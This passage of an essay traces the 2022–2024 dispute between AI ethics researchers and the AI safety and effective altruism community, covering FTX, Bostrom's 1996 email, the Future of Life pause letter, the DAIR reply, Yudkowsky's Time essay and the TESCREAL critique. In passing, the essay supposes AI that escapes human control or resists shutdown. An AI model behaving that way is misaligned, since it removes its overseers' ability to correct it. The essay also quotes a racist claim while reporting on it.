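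In the same month, the journalist Piper (2022) described the split to a general audience in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, written for Vox's section inspired by effective altruism. She pointed out that the two groups were often working on similar problems. In a passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022), she says that the camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other" and gives each one's complaint. Ethics researchers thought that alignment people were obsessed with problems that might never arise and often did not know what the ethics researchers worked on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had just conceded part of this on Twitter, writing that some people in long-term AI policy ignored or played down immediate harms.

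Many alignment people, in turn, thought that much of the "ethics" work at the big AI laboratories was public relations that let companies look responsible without changing what they built. After her time at Google, Gebru could have agreed with much of this. The two communities had similar suspicions of these companies, but each thought the companies were using the other community.

### FTX and the mood in November

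Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor after Moskovitz. In February 2022 he set up the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an adviser. By September the fund had committed about $160 million, spread over AI, pandemics and other causes. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy, having lent its customers' money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

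Aaronson gave *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* to a student club within days of FTX's collapse. He had been thinking of entering an essay contest run by the Future Fund, which no longer existed. He told the students that Bankman-Fried had gone from $15 billion to less than nothing in two days, and called this a "calamity" for a movement that had been counting on his money.

In the same lecture he compared the two communities, which he said "despise each other", to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, the rival groups in a Monty Python film. He thought the divide was partly intellectual, because people who worry about racist software and greedy companies may think that those who worry about a machine killing everyone have missed the point, and vice versa. He also thought it was political, since ethics people were nearly all on the left while alignment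 people were often centrists or libertarians.

Aaronson had stayed away from alignment for years because he thought the field had neither experiments nor rigorous theory. Without them, he thought, researchers risked "cult-like dynamics" in which people work on whatever the leaders call important. He changed his mind when systems such as GPT-3 gave researchers something to test. Critics of effective altruism made a similar complaint about the community's deference to its leaders, but Aaronson made it as a sympathiser and could say what had improved.

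Effective altruists discussed the hostility on their own online forum, after someone asked why the community "exemplified by Timnit Gebru" did not get along with theirs. Several respondents cited politics, and others cited differences in how soon each side expected human-level AI. One person said that some well-known ethics researchers attacked AI safety while safety researchers were neutral or friendly towards ethics, but added that popular writers close to effective altruism criticised AI ethics and that vicious anonymous Twitter accounts joined in. An ethics researcher who received all this at once could reasonably conclude that the AI safety community was hostile, even if no safety researcher had taken part. Another participant said that safety people's posts usually left the impression that fairness research was somewhere between useless and slightly good.

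Critics presented FTX as proof that they had been right. It supported Torres's point that the movement depended on a handful of very rich people. It is weaker evidence that longtermism leads people to commit crimes, because nobody can say how far Bankman-Fried's philosophy, rather than recklessness or greed, explains what he did. It has no bearing on whether engineers can control a very capable AI.

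### Gebru's essay and the money

At the end of that month, Gebru argued in her Wired essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of “AI Safety”* that the movement was shaping the AI research agenda and driving a race to build harmful systems. Gebru, the most prominent person in AI ethics, had now joined the dispute that Torres had started, and she made money its central issue.

The claim about the research agenda is accurate if it refers to research on AI safety, most of which Open Philanthropy paid for. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* gives an example of how concentrated the funding was. In 2022 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that human inability to control AI would end humanity, and the median answer was 10 percent. Campaigners quoted the figure widely. AI Impacts had received financial support from four organisations connected to effective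 altruism. The movement did not pay the researchers who answered, so this support does not make their answers false.

For AI research as a whole, the claim is much too strong. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, says that groups affiliated with effective altruism came to direct more than $400 million a year, but that total covers global poverty and farm animals as well as AI. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company two years later. Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board, and $30 million is enough to influence a young laboratory, but not to set the direction of an industry.

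Gebru's claim about a race has better support, and the strongest evidence is an investment rather than a grant. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company devoted to safety. Tallinn led its first funding round, worth $124 million, and Bankman-Fried led the second, worth $580 million. FTX invested about $500 million, roughly 70 percent of what Anthropic had raised by the time the exchange collapsed. Anthropic used its money to build large language models that competed with OpenAI's. Its founders argued that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced systems. They may be right, but they did add a competitor to a race that Google, Microsoft and Meta would have been in anyway.

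Taking money from AI investors does not mean that safety researchers served those investors' financial interests. Tallinn, for example, owned shares in an AI company and also funded people who wanted to slow such companies down. Gebru's own institute relies on foundation grants, and listing those foundations' investments would not refute her work. Funding is a reason to check research for bias, but the research still has to be judged on its merits.

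### Bostrom's 1996 email

Torres came across the email in 2022. In the mid-1990s Bostrom, then a graduate student in London, had belonged to the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed future technology. In a discussion there of offensive ways of speaking, he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reproduces more of the text. In the email, Bostrom said he did not dislike Black people but thought their average IQ was probably lower, and he used a racial slur to show how most people would hear his sentence.

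Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023 in *Apology for an Old Email*, explaining that someone had been searching the list's archive and that he feared a smear campaign. He "completely" repudiated the email, called the slur repulsive, and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He attributed differences in skills and "cognitive capacity" to unequal access to education, food and health care. He left to others the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, saying it was not his area. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide parental choice about genetic screening and some forms of enhancement.

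Many readers thought Bostrom's apology made things worse. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* pointed out that he had not explicitly apologised for the claim about IQ. Oxford's philosophy faculty said it rejected both the views and the language. A Black philosophy student told Cherwell she was terrified that someone who could have taught her would suggest her race made her less intelligent.

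On 11 January Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg linked to the apology in a Twitter thread on Bostrom's behalf. Some of the sharpest replies came from within effective altruism. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”* began as one effective altruist's Twitter thread. It calls the apology defensive and "cowardly" because Bostrom dwelt on the email's age and his enemies' motives, and it faults him for discussing race and intelligence without mentioning what earlier believers in such ideas had done. American eugenics programmes, for example, sterilised about 60,000 people. Another effective altruist wrote in *Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”* that the apology read like damage control from someone who might still hold the email's views to some degree.

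Others in the movement defended Bostrom. Under the reposted thread, a Nigerian commenter living in Britain wrote that the episode had slightly raised his opinion of Bostrom, because Bostrom had refused to profess beliefs he did not hold just to satisfy people. Someone replied that one man's intellectual honesty was not worth the harm to Black members and to the causes they worked for. So many people wanted to argue that the forum's moderators opened a *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology* and moved other posts about it off the front page for most users. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", according to a news report in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*.

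Oxford investigated for seven months. According to an extract that Bostrom added to his apology, the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed the apology was sincere.

### What the email could prove

Torres thought the email revealed the origins of longtermism. The article that announced the discovery appeared on 23 January and argued that longtermism drew on scientific racism (listed in Torres 2023, *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*). In February, Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics* extended the claim to the movement's intellectual ancestors and to other people connected with it. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, a later public conversation with Torres, Gebru says she approached Torres about writing a paper because of the eugenics angle. The acronym TESCREAL came out of that work. Bostrom's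 defenders thought the affair showed that critics would search through messages he wrote as a student to avoid answering his arguments.

Both readings mix up Bostrom's conduct with his philosophy. The email is good evidence of what he was willing to say in 1996, and the apology is evidence of how he dealt with it in 2023, but neither is evidence about whether a machine with badly chosen goals would resist shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made much the same argument about AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and the argument's strengths and weaknesses don't depend on Bostrom.

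Critics can object to some of Bostrom's published work without relying on the email. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported that he had once listed "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children until the species became "less brainy but more fertile". He added that the trend might not last and that genetic engineering could offset it. The passage still rests on contested assumptions about inherited intelligence and treats some people's children as a threat to humanity. Longtermists who say they want to protect humanity's "potential" also have to explain which traits it includes, and someone who has read the email has reason to look closely at Bostrom's answer. These objections do not apply to the argument that AI might kill the people alive today, which relies on neither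 dysgenic pressures nor a particular conception of a good future.

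## The pause letter and the DAIR statement, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked the whole industry for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful, and cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. The two communities had mostly argued about philosophy and donors until then. FLI's request gave them a policy to argue about, and the main exchange took three days.

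### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but most people first saw it on 28 or 29 March, after someone shared it on social media before the press embargo ended. The institute wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the important companies, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them.

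FLI wrote that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether humanity should let machines spread propaganda everywhere, automate even the fulfilling jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. It did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make those decisions. OpenAI had recently written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems. FLI replied, "That point is now." The letter does not use the word "extinction".

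FLI also called for measures that would outlast the pause: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, audits and certification, legal liability, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions that could handle economic and political disruption.

According to Communications of the ACM, the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, Stuart Russell, Musk, Tallinn and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign. Bengio explained that "machines can now converse with us and pretend to be human beings", which is close to the ethics researchers' worry about fluent text.

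### False signatures and Musk's money

Before the embargo ended, the letter's list of signatories included Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so Altman seemed to support halting his own company's work. FLI's Anthony Aguirre said that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks. Gorrell, in *“Ja Rule” “Signed” The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Altman's name then reappeared, and that the rapper Ja Rule's was near the top. Other impostors signed as Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. FLI stopped displaying new names until it could verify them. The fake signatures embarrassed FLI, which was asking companies for a verifiable pause, but those of Bengio, Russell and Musk were genuine.

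Critics also asked who funded FLI. The Musk Foundation gave it about €3.5 million in 2021 and was the largest donor FLI listed, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* at first described the foundation as FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits.

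Musk did have a commercial interest. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, on 9 March, and a halt at GPT-4's level would have given it time to catch up. That may explain why he signed, but it does not explain why Russell, who had published the same worry in a book four years earlier, signed too. Musk's interest also has no bearing on whether the worry is right.

### The first replies, 29 March

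Bender answered on Twitter on 29 March, in a thread that worked through the letter paragraph by paragraph with screenshots. NDTV quotes her calling the letter a "hot mess" that was "just dripping with AI hype". She began by identifying FLI as a longtermist organisation. She then objected to the opening sentence, about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", because "Stochastic Parrots" was about large language models, not hypothetical systems of that kind. She agreed that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race, but said that nobody had built a digital mind or was on the way to building one. As evidence for human-competitive AI, FLI gave a Microsoft paper about "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 and OpenAI's own technical report. Bender dismissed the first as fiction and the second as advertising.

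In posts that ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research* reproduces, she said the dangers were the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments. She still supported the letter's proposals for watermarks, for liability as long as it clearly fell on people and companies, and for public research money, though she wanted that money to go mainly to fields outside computer science that study what these systems do to people. She also objected to the letter's vocabulary. "Aligned" sounded to her like code for fantasies about human-level AI, and she thought "loyal" suggested a machine with a will of its own.

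Bender responded to FLI's concern about control by saying that companies could control ChatGPT simply by not offering it to everyone. FLI's concern was that developers cannot reliably determine what a model will do once people use it. Both claims are true, but Bender's supports regulating the decision to release a product, while FLI's also supports regulating training.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his doctoral student, replied the same day in AI Snake Oil with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks, but objected that FLI had picked the speculative version of each. They argued that the hard part of propaganda is spreading lies rather than writing them, so people trusting chatbots that get things wrong was the more serious problem. The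 news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. FLI asked about the end of all jobs, but companies were already using artists' work without payment, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor worried about hackers tricking AI assistants into leaking personal data, rather than the loss of civilisation.

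They also thought a pause would not work. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, the necessary knowledge was widespread, and a compressed model already ran on a 2020 MacBook. They preferred to regulate each use of AI under product-safety and consumer-protection law. Their argument is sound for models that companies have already released, because nobody can recall a file from thousands of laptops, but it is weaker for the training that FLI wanted to halt. Meta had used a large cluster of specialised chips to train the model that ran on the MacBook, and only a few companies could afford to train anything beyond GPT-4.

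### Gebru, Mitchell and the DAIR statement, 30 and 31 March

Gebru posted on 30 March that one of the paper's main points was the harm done by "CLAIMING" that language models rival human intelligence. She complained that FLI's staff "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper". In other posts reported by Vice, she found it ironic that FLI wanted to pause everything more powerful than GPT-4 without addressing the many concerns about GPT-4 itself. She mentioned data theft and poorly paid African workers who developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

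On 31 March Margaret Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted a story about AI that benefited FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

The same day, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply through DAIR, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. According to its summary, the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. PC Gamer reproduces the statement's list of harms: companies exploited workers and took data to make products that profit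 a few, synthetic media reproduced oppression and endangered the information people rely on, and power was concentrating in a few hands.

They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, particularly watermarking, which they noted they had proposed themselves in 2021 (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the sensible parts. In an explanation posted by the digital-ethics writer Per Axbom (2023), they said hype is harmful because people who believe a sentient being is behind the text will trust what it tells them and blame the machine for what its builders did.

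The statement also rejects the letter's picture of the future. FLI had written about giving society time to adapt to powerful AI. The four replied that the race towards larger models was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which society could make differently. Data & Society, a New York research institute, endorsed their account of present harms. Its *AI Harms Are Already Here* called for rules based on people's rights and suggested starting from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in October 2022.

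### The two texts compared

| | Pause letter | DAIR statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Ever more capable systems that nobody can control, as well as propaganda and lost jobs | Exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and concentrated power |
| Who causes it | Laboratories in a race, and eventually the machines themselves | People and companies that build and deploy the systems for profit |
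| Training larger models | A halt of at least six months, which governments impose if necessary | No call for a pause |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same |
| Outside oversight | New regulators, audits, and tracking of computing power | Rules that force companies to disclose training data and model designs |
| Liability | For "AI-caused harm" | Builders answer for what their products put out |
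| Work | Institutions to cope with disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices |
| Who should decide | Governments and independent experts, not technology executives | The people AI affects most, not technology executives |

Legislators could have written a useful law from the rows on synthetic media, oversight and liability without settling the other disagreements. The letter and the statement differ less on liability than their wording suggests, since a court can only make a person or a company pay for "AI-caused harm". The DAIR authors still had a point about the phrase, because it makes harm sound like something that happens to everyone, including the company responsible.

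The two sides' proposals for oversight depended on each other. FLI answered Mitchell's question about "more powerful than GPT-4" by suggesting a limit on the computation used in a training run. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so outsiders could not have known where the limit was. FLI's pause would have required much the same openness that the DAIR statement demanded.

The two sides did disagree about the pause itself. Gebru and Narayanan were right that six months without a GPT-5 would have done nothing for the artists or the workers, since the Future of Life Institute confirmed that its call did not cover systems already on the market. Their criticism does not apply to the letter's other proposals, some of which would have covered GPT-4. Whether the pause was worthwhile depends on whether the next few models would be dangerous in a new way, and Gebru and her co-authors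 on the DAIR statement thought they would not be.

### Did FLI misrepresent "Stochastic Parrots"?

FLI's letter opens with the claim that AI able to compete with human intelligence can pose "profound risks to society and humanity, as shown by extensive research". The footnote lists 12 works in alphabetical order, so the paper by Bender and her colleagues comes first. Tegmark told Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." The citation fails by that standard, because Bender and her colleagues had denied that language models understand anything and could hardly endorse a sentence about human-competitive intelligence.

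FLI could have given a better defence. The systems it had in mind were GPT-4 and its successors, which are large language models, and "Stochastic Parrots" warned about the risks of building ever larger ones. MIT Technology Review quotes its introduction on whether "enough thought has been put into" those risks. A writer can cite research on a product's dangers while disagreeing with the researchers about what the product is, but should tell readers about the disagreement, which FLI did not do.

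Gebru's word "opposite" was also too strong. Both documents say companies were rushing into larger models without enough thought for the risks, as Bender pointed out in her thread. But they contradict each other on whether to credit the models with intelligence.

The computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen had a similar complaint. Her 2022 paper argued that AI already in use could worsen existential threats by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. FLI had cited the paper for a claim about capable machines, but its argument did not depend on them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the footnote also cites, stood by the letter. FLI probably gathered all the work it knew on the dangers of AI and cited it in support of one sentence. That is careless, but it is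 different from inventing support, and FLI would have gained little by trying to deceive readers with citations to authors who were sure to object.

### The letter's defenders

Accused of ignoring present harms, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, job losses and environmental damage. It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. Vice reported that at a press conference on 29 March, Bengio warned about the concentration of power and Tegmark said the current risk was losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". FLI's leaders clearly shared some of the concerns in the DAIR statement, though the letter itself contained little about bias or exploited workers.

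On hype, FLI said it assumed that human-level AI was possible and might arrive sooner than many people expected, but admitted that it might be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that high marks in exams designed for humans are weak evidence of a model's usefulness, which was a fair objection in 2023. Since then, models have proved open conjectures, which makes them competitive with experts at some very hard tasks. FLI's forecast has therefore held up better than the charge of hype, though this does not show that such models will escape human control.

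FLI's precedent was a pause in biology in the 1970s, when scientists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules, and then resumed the work. The episode shows that researchers can restrain themselves when they fear an accident. It is weaker evidence that companies will do the same when they have spent billions of dollars and expect their rivals to overtake them, and FLI itself blamed a race in the letter.

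Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a well-known sceptic about language models, signed the letter and then spent much of 29 March arguing with critics on Twitter. ForkLog reports that one critic suggested the signatories were white people who did not care about algorithmic bias. Marcus replied that this misrepresented him, since he had repeatedly argued that existing systems perpetuate past bias. "We desperately need to stop dichotomizing," he wrote. He told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect but its spirit was right. Marcus did not fit the usual descriptions the two sides gave of each other, because he shared Bender's low opinion of the models and still wanted to slow their development.

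Other signatories were skeptical of the letter's central demand. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, tweeted within hours that he did not think a pause would do much and had signed to support transparency, coordination and better governance. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed on the first day and told Shani Murray that he doubted whether anyone could carry out a real pause.

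These were not isolated cases. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two young researchers from MIT, interviewed 37 expert signatories. They reported in Communications of the ACM that many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and that for many, existential risk was not the main concern. All 37 thought companies were deploying advanced models too fast and with too little testing. They also worried about lost jobs, and some raised the power of large technology companies, the treatment of the workers who label data, and the environment. The sample was small, given that tens of thousands signed, and people who agree to an interview may be more thoughtful than the rest. Still, the study is good evidence against treating a signature as a declaration of longtermism, and it means FLI could not count every signature as support for a pause.

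Torres traced the problem to the letter's origins, telling Popular Science (*There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*) that longtermists had presented human-level AI as a saviour, billionaires had believed them, companies had started building it, and the same people were now "freaking out" at the speed. Anthropic's funding partly fits this history. But people who helped start a race can be right that it has become dangerous, and may be well placed to know.

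### Yudkowsky's essay in Time

TIME published an essay by Yudkowsky on 29 March, the day many people first read the letter. He respected those who had signed and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he had refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent machine with anything like current methods, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Engineers could not learn from this failure as they normally do, he argued, because nobody would survive it. He thought making such a machine safe could easily take thirty years.

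Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, including military ones. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap as programmers found ways to train models with less computing power. If a country outside the agreement started to build a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of a nuclear exchange. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that containment would fail because AI was getting cheaper. Yudkowsky's plan accounts for the falling cost by lowering the cap, and its provision for airstrikes shows how much force containment might require.

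Some readers accused him of advocating violence, or even nuclear strikes. On 30 and 31 March he explained on Twitter that he still opposed the first use of nuclear weapons, and that the risk he meant was retaliation by the country under attack. The essay's wording supports what he said about nuclear weapons. He also argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that honest advocates admit it. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that an alliance ready to bomb outsiders would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

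Effective altruists disagreed about the essay in the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post on their forum that quotes it at length. One participant had shown the essay to four friends outside the movement. One found the danger hard to understand but favoured slowing down drastically, and another wanted safeguards but thought the essay overwrought. Others feared that it would alienate people who were sympathetic to safety work and wanted to use AI for good. One commenter cited Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria, which had not led to war, and another pointed out that in those cases a nuclear power had attacked countries without nuclear weapons.

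One commenter, who put the chance of doom below 20 percent, called the plan "absolutely insane". Whether a strike would reduce expected deaths depends on how much of that risk comes from the data centre being struck. Suppose the strike had a 10 percent chance of starting a war that killed four billion people, an expected loss of 400 million lives. If the data centre had a 20 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss from leaving it alone would be 1.6 billion, and the strike would be the smaller risk. But the 20 percent figure covers the whole industry over many years. If the data centre had only a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected loss would be 80 million, and the strike would be five times worse. Yudkowsky's policy requires near certainty about particular machines, and much of the safety community did not have that certainty.

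Yudkowsky's essay changed the public argument because FLI had written about losing control of civilisation, while he wrote about everybody dying, including his partner's young daughter. When the DAIR authors complained two days later about a fantasised "apocalypse", the word described his essay better than FLI's letter. A reporter raised the subject at a White House press briefing. The essay made FLI's request look moderate, but it also let anyone who already suspected safety advocates of putting a speculative future above living people quote one of their founders on bombing data centres.

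### After March 2023

No laboratory paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though it was still extending GPT-4. Google, Anthropic and Meta kept training larger models, and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter did bring public attention to the subject, which was the main goal of many signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their objection into a general theory. In April 2025, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarised their case for regarding AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. They expect AI to have large effects but reject both utopian and dystopian views that treat it like a separate species. Gebru still runs DAIR. Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025), a profile by one of DAIR's funders, presents her work as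 a response to racism and bias in algorithms. Bender has held the same position since 2023. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes AI companies' warnings about their own products as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and exploited labour.

FLI's demands became stricter. In a September 2025 statement, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed that statement, about four times as many as signed the pause letter. FLI also began to write more about the concerns of AI ethics researchers. In October 2023 it published a letter with the youth group Encode Justice that proposed three US policies against both present harms and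 emerging threats. FLI's March 2026 declaration warns that companies racing to replace people are "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", one of Bender's main complaints in her thread.

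## TESCREAL: the word, the argument and the replies

When the pause letter came out, Gebru and Torres had already spent several months on a paper about why anyone would want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do nearly any task people do with their minds. They traced the ambition to seven movements and formed the acronym TESCREAL from the movements' initials. The word spread on Twitter a year before the paper appeared, so many people saw the label before they read the argument, if they read it at all.

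### The seven names

Torres coined the acronym to shorten sentences. In a public conversation with Gebru that Truthdig hosted in July 2023, Torres gave Bostrom as an example. He was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, worked closely with the leading cosmist, had ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Repeating such a list for every person made the drafts unmanageable. The Truthdig conversation and Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a public explainer based on the finished paper, define the seven roughly as follows:

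- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to change their own bodies and minds, for example to live far longer or become much more intelligent, until they are "posthuman".
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, a libertarian one that began in 1988 and expected intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit.
- Singularitarianism expects AI to start improving itself and cause a sudden break in history, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil dated to 2045.
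- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, wants humans to merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism is the movement around LessWrong, whose members try to train themselves out of biased thinking and often conclude that AI matters more than anything else.
- Effective altruism, which supplies both the second E and the A, tries to find and fund what does the most good.
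- Longtermism makes improving the very long-term future a key moral priority.

Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the TESCREAL bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top of it, because longtermism combines the other movements' themes into a single view of what the future should be.

### From a Stanford talk to Wikipedia

Gebru presented the argument long before the paper came out. On 15 February 2023, she told about 150 people at Stanford that AGI "has roots in first wave eugenics" and asked who would get to live in the utopia technology companies were promising, according to The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom* (2023). She used the acronym in a recorded talk, and Torres explained it in a Twitter thread in March.

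Solana soon gave the recording a hostile review in *Robots are Racist*, a column he wrote the week after Yudkowsky's essay in TIME. He summed up her message as "People who want to build AGI are basically Nazis". He also attributed her criticism of the pause letter to a craving for attention, which does not answer the criticism.

In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio cited Bostrom in a blog post about how a "rogue AI" might arise. Gebru wrote in a thread that Bengio had "decided to FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle". She reproduced Bostrom's 1996 email, pointed out that the pause letter, which Bengio had signed, also cited Bostrom, and told Bengio to start by "cleaning your own damn house". People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) reported on the thread on 24 May.

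Gebru had reason to question why Bengio was relying on Bostrom four months after the email became public, since a Turing Award winner lends authority to the people he cites. But citing a philosopher on superintelligence does not make anyone an Extropian or a cosmist, and her only evidence for placing Bengio in the TESCREAL bundle was the citation and his signature. She also exaggerated Bostrom's record when she wrote that he had spent his "entire career" raising awareness of "dysgenic pressures", which were one entry in a list of risks he published in 2002.

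Torres (2023) wrote in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used or investigated the word "TESCREAL" by the middle of June. Torres also reported that Marc Andreessen, a billionaire venture capitalist, had for a while described himself on Twitter as "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". Andreessen is a prominent accelerationist, which means he wants companies to build AI faster and with few restrictions.

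Torres later guessed that Andreessen had dropped the word once he realised it was not a compliment. It seems more likely that he knew all along and was joking, since hardly anyone had used the word as praise. Other Twitter users made the same joke by calling themselves "LGBTESCREAL".

TESCREAL had its own Wikipedia article for some months. After someone nominated it for deletion, editors decided on 15 November 2023 to merge it into Gebru's biography, and then argued over what the biography should say. The only detailed discussion one editor could find was a critical essay by the sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. Wikipedia does not allow self-published sources for claims about living people, but the editor argued that the essay was about a theory rather than about Gebru. Another editor replied that a source "characterizing her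 as a conspiracist" was obviously about her.

Editors removed the article on TESCREAL because the word had attracted very little independent writing, even after half a year of heavy use on social media. An anonymous reader suspected that they had removed it "out of retaliation".

### The First Monday paper

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence" in the journal First Monday in April 2024. It appeared in a special issue, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024), which also carried the study of how AI safety advocates spread their ideas. The editors thought that computer science journals could not host this kind of work. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes them as saying that what authors can say in those journals "appears to be constrained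 by the power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper section by section. Its argument comes down to five premises:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six movements are closely connected to it.
2. The same people and donors appear in several of the movements, which have kept some of the eugenicists' attitudes, above all a preoccupation with IQ.
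3. The movements share a picture of the future in which AGI brings a posthuman paradise, unless a badly designed AGI kills everyone first.
4. This picture drives the race to build AGI.
5. Nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything, and the attempt to build one already uses up resources, exploits workers and helps companies avoid responsibility.

Gebru and Torres conclude that trying to build AGI is harmful whether or not anyone succeeds. They do not say that everyone working on AGI holds TESCREAL beliefs, and they accept that many of these people don't know how close they are to those beliefs.

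As an alternative they want "well-defined, well-scoped systems", meaning programs with a stated purpose that engineers can test against that purpose. In her recorded talk, Gebru contrasted Facebook, which she said had claimed to solve translation for every language while handling several Ethiopian languages badly, with Lesan, a small company that did better work on them but could not get funding. (Solana objected that she did not mention her own partnership with Lesan.)

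### Does the ancestry matter?

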